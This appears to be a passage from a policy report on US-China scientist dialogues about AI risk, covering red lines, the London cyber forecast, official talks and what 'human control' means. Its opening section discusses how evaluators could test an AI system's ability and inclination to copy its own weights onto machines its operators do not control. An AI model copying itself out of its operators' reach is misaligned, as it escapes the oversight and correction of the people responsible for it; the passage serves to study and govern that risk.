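To enforce the Beijing rule against self-replication, a regulator would need a definition of self-replication, a test for it, a threshold for failing the test, and access to the system.

The definition could start from the Beijing text, which forbids any system that is "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" and counts building a new system of similar or greater ability as copying. Read literally, this is very broad, because an AI agent that can run ordinary computer commands can copy any file it can open, including its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The regulator would also have to decide whether a company that lets agents help train its next model has given "explicit" approval for each step, or only once at the start. A narrower rule might cover a system that, without approval, gets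 a working copy of itself running on a machine its operators don't control.

To test for self-replication, evaluators could place the system in a sealed network with its own weights, a spare machine and a few obstacles, such as a missing password. In some runs they would tell it to copy itself, to see whether it can. The Beijing wording concerns only this ability, but evaluators could also test the system's inclination by giving it an unrelated task and seeing whether it copies itself anyway.

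The threshold is harder to meet than it looks. If a system succeeds in one attempt out of a hundred, the chance that it fails all of a thousand independent attempts is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. A popular model might make a thousand attempts in a day. Evaluators also can't easily prove that the success rate is low. Even 300 failures in a row would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system succeeds less than about 1 per cent of the time.

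Of these four things, the later statements deal best with access. In Venice, the signatories asked for outside auditors to have enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. They also proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability at which stricter checks begin, but gave no numbers. The Shanghai signatories wanted red lines to be verifiable, and those in London asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity for testing, though only for cyber and biological abilities. A regulator could not tell from the five statements what result should make it stop a release.

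Other groups have tried to fill these gaps. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for several dangers, including self-replication, and an accompanying report tested 18 models against them. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* proposes that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere work out what evidence to require and how to run independent checks without exposing a model's weights. Agreement gets harder as the lines get more specific. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) lists detailed proposals from a meeting in Athens but says they had "notable support" rather than full consensus.

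### Realism or retreat?

The Oxford and Beijing statements and the *Science* paper of May 2024 all demand that a third of AI research spending go to safety. The demand became weaker in the Venice statement, apparently during editing. The version that Gardels printed says that new global funds for safety research should eventually reach "a third" of AI research and development, while the version in IDAIS's collected text says "a significant fraction", which sets no specific amount. Even the stronger version is not quite the same as the earlier demand, because the money would go to independent researchers rather than stay within companies' own budgets. The London statement contains no spending target.

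The signatories' main fear has also changed. At Ditchley and in Beijing they wrote of existential risk, and in Venice they wrote of catastrophe for all humanity. In London they warned of "societal-scale harm" and mentioned loss of control only in the last paragraph. The London statement also omits the earlier red lines and international enforcement body.

There is a good case that this is realism. Washington and Beijing don't have to trust each other to fear the same terrorist, and each can screen DNA orders or protect its power grid without checking what the other is doing. Other meetings have settled on similar subjects. In July 2026 the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai named threats to critical infrastructure, and Brookings' *From Geneva*, an interview with an American veteran of a separate track-two dialogue, covers shared worries about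 cyber and biological risks. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met that September, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down, according to SCSP (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

The London text also contains a firmer demand. Its signatories wanted a "legal compact", rather than voluntary promises alone, to set the level of cyber ability at which developers must test a model and delay its release. That goes further than American policy. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* explains that the executive order Trump signed in June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme and rejects mandatory licensing.

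But the threat is easy to agree on partly because the text leaves out what the two governments do to each other. It does not mention state hackers, and its English and Chinese versions define non-state actors differently. The English term covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities, while the Chinese term means people acting without a government's authorisation. A private contractor who breaks into a foreign power station on official orders could therefore count as a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese. The stakes also differ, from "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in English to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese.

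The clearest sign of retreat is that the London statement does not mention red lines. In Beijing, the signatories had said that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Two years later, in London, they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which comes very close to that line, if it doesn't cross it. They proposed delays and identity checks in response. They may have concluded that a ban was no longer possible, but they did not say so. They may also have been addressing a different subject without having changed their minds, since the Shanghai signatories had asked for global red lines only nine months before.

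### The London forecast

The one prediction with a deadline in the London statement is that within a year (by April 2027), non-state actors with "minimal capacity" will gain access to certain cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have.

The reasoning behind this forecast can be reconstructed from two sources. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 7 April 2026, ten days before the meeting, the American company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could discover and exploit unknown security flaws. If the 3-to-12-month lag that the Singapore Consensus gives for open-weight models also holds for hacking, a model with similar abilities should become available for anyone to download between July 2026 and April 2027. The forecast could still fail if developers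 of open-weight models removed hacking material from their training data, or if using such a model well took more skill than the signatories assumed.

By late August 2026, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had signed an open letter calling for stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks (MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft urge govts to boost defenses against AI cyber attacks* (2026)). This shows that the industry took the danger seriously, though some signatories also sell the AI-powered defences the letter recommends. The letter is not evidence that unskilled attackers had become as capable as states.

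A rise in the number of attacks would not show whether the forecast was right either, because criminals can use AI to carry out familiar attacks faster and more cheaply. It would be better evidence if a security agency found that someone without much money or training had carried out the kind of attack that once needed a state's resources. Since the forecast concerns access rather than use, it could also come true without a real attack, if evaluators showed in a test that a novice could carry one out with a freely available model. Even then, the signatories and their critics could disagree about whether the forecast was right, because the signatories did not say which capabilities they meant by "certain".

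## Effects on governments and on trust between the two sides

American and Chinese officials have held two formal discussions of AI risk since the scientists began publishing together, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Three of the five IDAIS meetings took place in between, so the scientists kept talking while their governments had stopped. It is less clear whether this helped the governments start again.

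### The official record

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to open an official dialogue on AI when they met on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Concordia AI noted at the time in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the agenda could include the "risks of advanced AI systems". The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Ryan Hass, a former American official who worked on China policy, calls the attempt "shambolic" in a Brookings interview.

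In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes this agreement to the Geneva talks. The agreement added little to US commitments, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human involved in such decisions. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk until 2026.

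Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. In September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, and China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)).

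Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is a standing dialogue on AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same arrangements but said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term that Xinhua's list doesn't use. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel.

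Trump publicly opposed doing more. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the US Justice Department. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) observed that this did not fit well with what Trump's own Treasury secretary was proposing to the Chinese.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). China's public summary of the dialogue mentioned neither subject, and a week later the governments hadn't announced a date for the November exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*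 (2026).

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese account, reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control but mentions no military agreement. Beijing has not confirmed one, so the claim that Xi agreed rests on the American account.

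The dialogue is fragile because it is part of the trade consultations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. China has also suspended talks over unrelated disputes before. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China broke off several military and law-enforcement dialogues and the talks on climate change.

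### What became of the demands

The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to register powerful models. China made companies register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, but it had adopted those rules before the Ditchley meeting and designed them largely to control chatbot output. In the United States, Biden signed an order in October 2023 requiring developers to report their largest training runs. Officials had been drafting it for months, so the Ditchley statement can hardly have caused it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the voluntary scheme he created in June 2026 does not require registration.

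Neither government has adopted the five red lines from Beijing as law. China has come closer, with guidance that companies don't have to follow. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee released in September 2025, warns about loss of control and about AI spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The two governments' joint position on nuclear weapons works like a red line, but it restricts what states do with AI, while the Beijing list restricts the systems themselves.

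The Global Call for AI Red Lines was a wider attempt, organised by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had announced the Ditchley statement, with The Future Society and a French safety centre. Maria Ressa presented it at the UN in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Bengio and Hinton. They asked governments to reach an international political agreement on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers gave examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions and banning systems that copy themselves, but left the choice to governments. This made the call easier to sign and gave governments less to accept or refuse. Less than a month before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement. Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

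The spending demand has had the least effect. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has required companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, or promised to spend public money in that proportion. The signatories had themselves dropped the figure by September 2024, so officials were under little pressure to adopt it.

Verification has attracted more interest outside government than inside it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council in September 2026 to begin with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then to build systems that let governments check each other's compliance. The US and China have announced nothing of the kind from their dialogue. Exchanging advice on how to test models, as Bessent suggested, would help each side examine its own systems but would not let it check the other's.

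The incident channel comes closest to what the scientists asked for. In Venice they proposed agreements to prepare for AI emergencies, and two years later the governments agreed on a way to warn each other. But governments have been setting up crisis lines since the Cold War, so they could have thought of this one without the scientists' statement.

### Why the talks restarted

New cyber capabilities explain the timing of possible talks between the US and China better than the scientists' statements do. The scientists published statements in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, and no talks followed. Then Anthropic restricted the hacking-capable Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and within a month journalists were reporting that the two governments might open discussions on AI. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggested the connection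 in its title. Bessent said the aim of the discussions was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The London statement, which the scientists had signed in April, covered the same subject, but the scientists and the governments could both have been reacting to Mythos.

Summit politics is another possible explanation. The two presidents planned to meet up to four times in 2026, and each meeting needs results to announce. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the prospects for the dialogue while at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, warns that both sides may want talks mainly to add to a list of outcomes otherwise dominated by disputes, or to look responsible. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media said that Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared that Beijing was pulling ahead.

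The scientists may have influenced what officials worried about, even if they didn't influence when officials met. The best written evidence is an essay that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, published on the day Trump arrived in Beijing. According to AI Safety in China's summary, the essay cites the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that AI is advancing quickly and that its risks have become a global issue. It gives Mythos as an example and warns that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. This shows that analysts close to China's security establishment had read the report and found it useful, but not that any negotiator had. The essay also cites a report that governments commissioned, not one of the IDAIS statements.

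Some signatories also argued in person for talks. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed three of the statements, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. She also founded the centre at Tsinghua that runs a separate dialogue with Brookings, so even if she persuaded officials, it would be hard to tell which of her activities had done so.

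### What Xi means by control

Xi's own statements are the most suggestive, though inconclusive, evidence that the scientists were heard. In a speech to the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, he called for AI that is "secure and controllable". In September, standing beside Trump, he said that AI development must always be under human control. Roytburg noticed that this closely resembled Bengio's remarks to the Security Council a day earlier about AI that "demonstrably remains under our control".

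Kimmel doubts that the shared vocabulary means much. "Controllable" may refer to protecting users, or to protecting China's technology industry and national security from foreigners. Chinese regulators have used *anquan kekong*, "secure and controllable", in the second sense since the mid-2010s, for equipment that a foreign supplier cannot spy through or switch off. An alignment researcher who hears "controllable" thinks of a system that obeys correction even when it has reasons to resist, while a Chinese official may be thinking of a chip that doesn't depend on an American supplier.

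"Human control" is harder to read this way because it contrasts people with machines rather than Chinese suppliers with foreign ones. The September remark is therefore better evidence of concern about AI itself than the July slogan. It is still poor evidence of the scientists' influence, because China had already called for AI to always remain under human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, before the Ditchley statement appeared. The phrase also doesn't specify who should have control. A party that wants to supervise every powerful technology can sincerely call for human control without having thought about deceptive models.

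Policy would be better evidence than further speeches of what Beijing means by "control". If the government required developers to test models for deception or self-replication, and delayed a Chinese company's model that failed, it would be hard to argue that "control" meant only independence from American suppliers.

### What researchers have measured

In *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared more than 40 US and Chinese policy and corporate documents. They read the texts in their original languages and sorted them by the risks described and the remedies proposed. They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and support for consulting a wide range of groups.

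These are fairly mild subjects, and two governments can arrive at them separately. The study helps a negotiator choose an agenda, but it wasn't designed to show whether contact between scientists caused the overlap. Testing that would require comparing documents from before and after the statements, preferably on a point that only the scientists raised.

Co-authorship is a more direct sign of trust, since people who write a paper together have to rely on each other's work. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) used existing research cooperation between the two countries as a case study. They asked whether working together on a subject could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm, and concluded that verification methods and shared protocols were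 suitable subjects. Bengio is a co-author, so the paper is partly the signatories' own case for continuing to cooperate.

Joint papers would be weak evidence that the statements had an effect. American and Chinese researchers co-wrote papers long before 2023, often because one had studied in the other's country. Crediting the dialogues would require showing that co-authorship on safety rose faster than co-authorship in AI generally, and that people who attended the meetings, or their students, accounted for the difference.

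Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in official talks with China and six participants in unofficial ("track-two") dialogues on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for their value and for the chance that official talks could make progress on them. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials gave a better than even chance of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The track-two participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

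Kimmel's poll can't settle anything, because it covered only thirteen people, most of them his professional contacts, and no Chinese officials. Still, those who had negotiated with Beijing and those who attend unofficial dialogues disagreed more about what is possible than about what matters. The topics that scored best overall were chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, and non-state actors; they did not include loss of control.

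### A dialogue without a manifesto

Brookings and Tsinghua have run a track-two dialogue on AI and national security since about 2019. The participants, mostly foreign-policy specialists, discuss how AI could lead the two countries into an unintended war. Brookings says mutual interest rather than mutual trust has sustained the dialogue. David Edelman, an American participant who used to work in government, says officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, but they can let outsiders explore an idea, then adopt it or deny any connection with it.

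This comparison suggests that trust may be less necessary than supporters of joint statements assume. The two sides can discuss how a malfunctioning system could look like an attack as long as each believes the other also wants to avoid an accidental war, even if it doubts the other's sincerity about AI safety. A government can also disown an idea more easily if it was discussed in private than if its best-known scientists have signed it in public.

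Brookings is describing its own work, though, and doesn't claim to have caused any official agreement. Hass says progress comes in jumps after meetings at which nothing seems to happen. That may well be true, but it makes the dialogue hard to judge, because a fruitless meeting can never count as evidence of failure.

### Objections, and how good the replies are

Many people in both capitals think that the main AI danger is the other country. In the interview where he announced the military agreement, Bessent also said that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In Beijing, a state-media article accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. People who see the other country as the main danger may read a joint statement as a trick to slow down their own side.

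Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who works with Edelman on the Brookings dialogue, replies that the two sides should set aside a sweeping agreement and work on narrow risks they plainly share, such as AI-enabled attacks by non-state actors. An article published by Tsinghua CISS, where she is deputy director, cites signs that the two countries are starting to converge on the importance of AI safety. On the Chinese side, it mentions that DeepSeek chief executive Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie have both recently talked in public about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) and about evaluating its safety. Xiao's reply is persuasive for terrorism and accidents, but it doesn't help with red lines on the most capable systems, where restraint by one country could give the other an advantage.

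Readers may also reasonably doubt whether Chinese participants speak for themselves. Between 11 and 14 May 2026, as Trump was arriving for a summit, scholars at two universities and a state think tank all published essays in favour of careful cooperation with Washington. They may have been following an official line, or their editors may have wanted articles about the summit that week, as editors anywhere would. The essays made different points. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, while Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that China would not be "folded passively" into rules that America had written. An American negotiator could learn something from either essay, even if both scholars had cleared their texts beforehand. But it would be a mistake to treat their agreement as independent confirmation of what Western scientists think.

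The Western signatories, by contrast, can say what they like, but the current administration has little reason to listen. Bengio co-chairs a scientific panel at the UN, and Trump has dismissed the UN's attempts to govern AI. The administration may be more willing to listen to Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Both asked the Security Council for faster sharing of information about incidents, but Bessent had already proposed a notification system to the Chinese, so their speeches weren't the source of that proposal either. Kimmel thinks AI safety experts need to sharpen their message for officials who are wary after years of failed talks with Beijing. He also wants Washington to ask for the experts' advice through a public consultation, as it did when it set up a new trade board with China.

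Even a receptive official needs someone to talk to on the other side. The US Treasury and China's commerce ministry, which have led the new talks, specialise in trade. America has a government centre that tests AI models, but China's nearest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions rather than a regulator. According to a Carnegie article cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), some of China's leading AI thinkers set it up themselves. Scientists who know each other could tell officials whom to call about a particular model, which is perhaps the most practical use of their contacts.

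An emergency line between governments does not guarantee that the other side will answer. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' emergency line, but the Chinese side did not connect the call.
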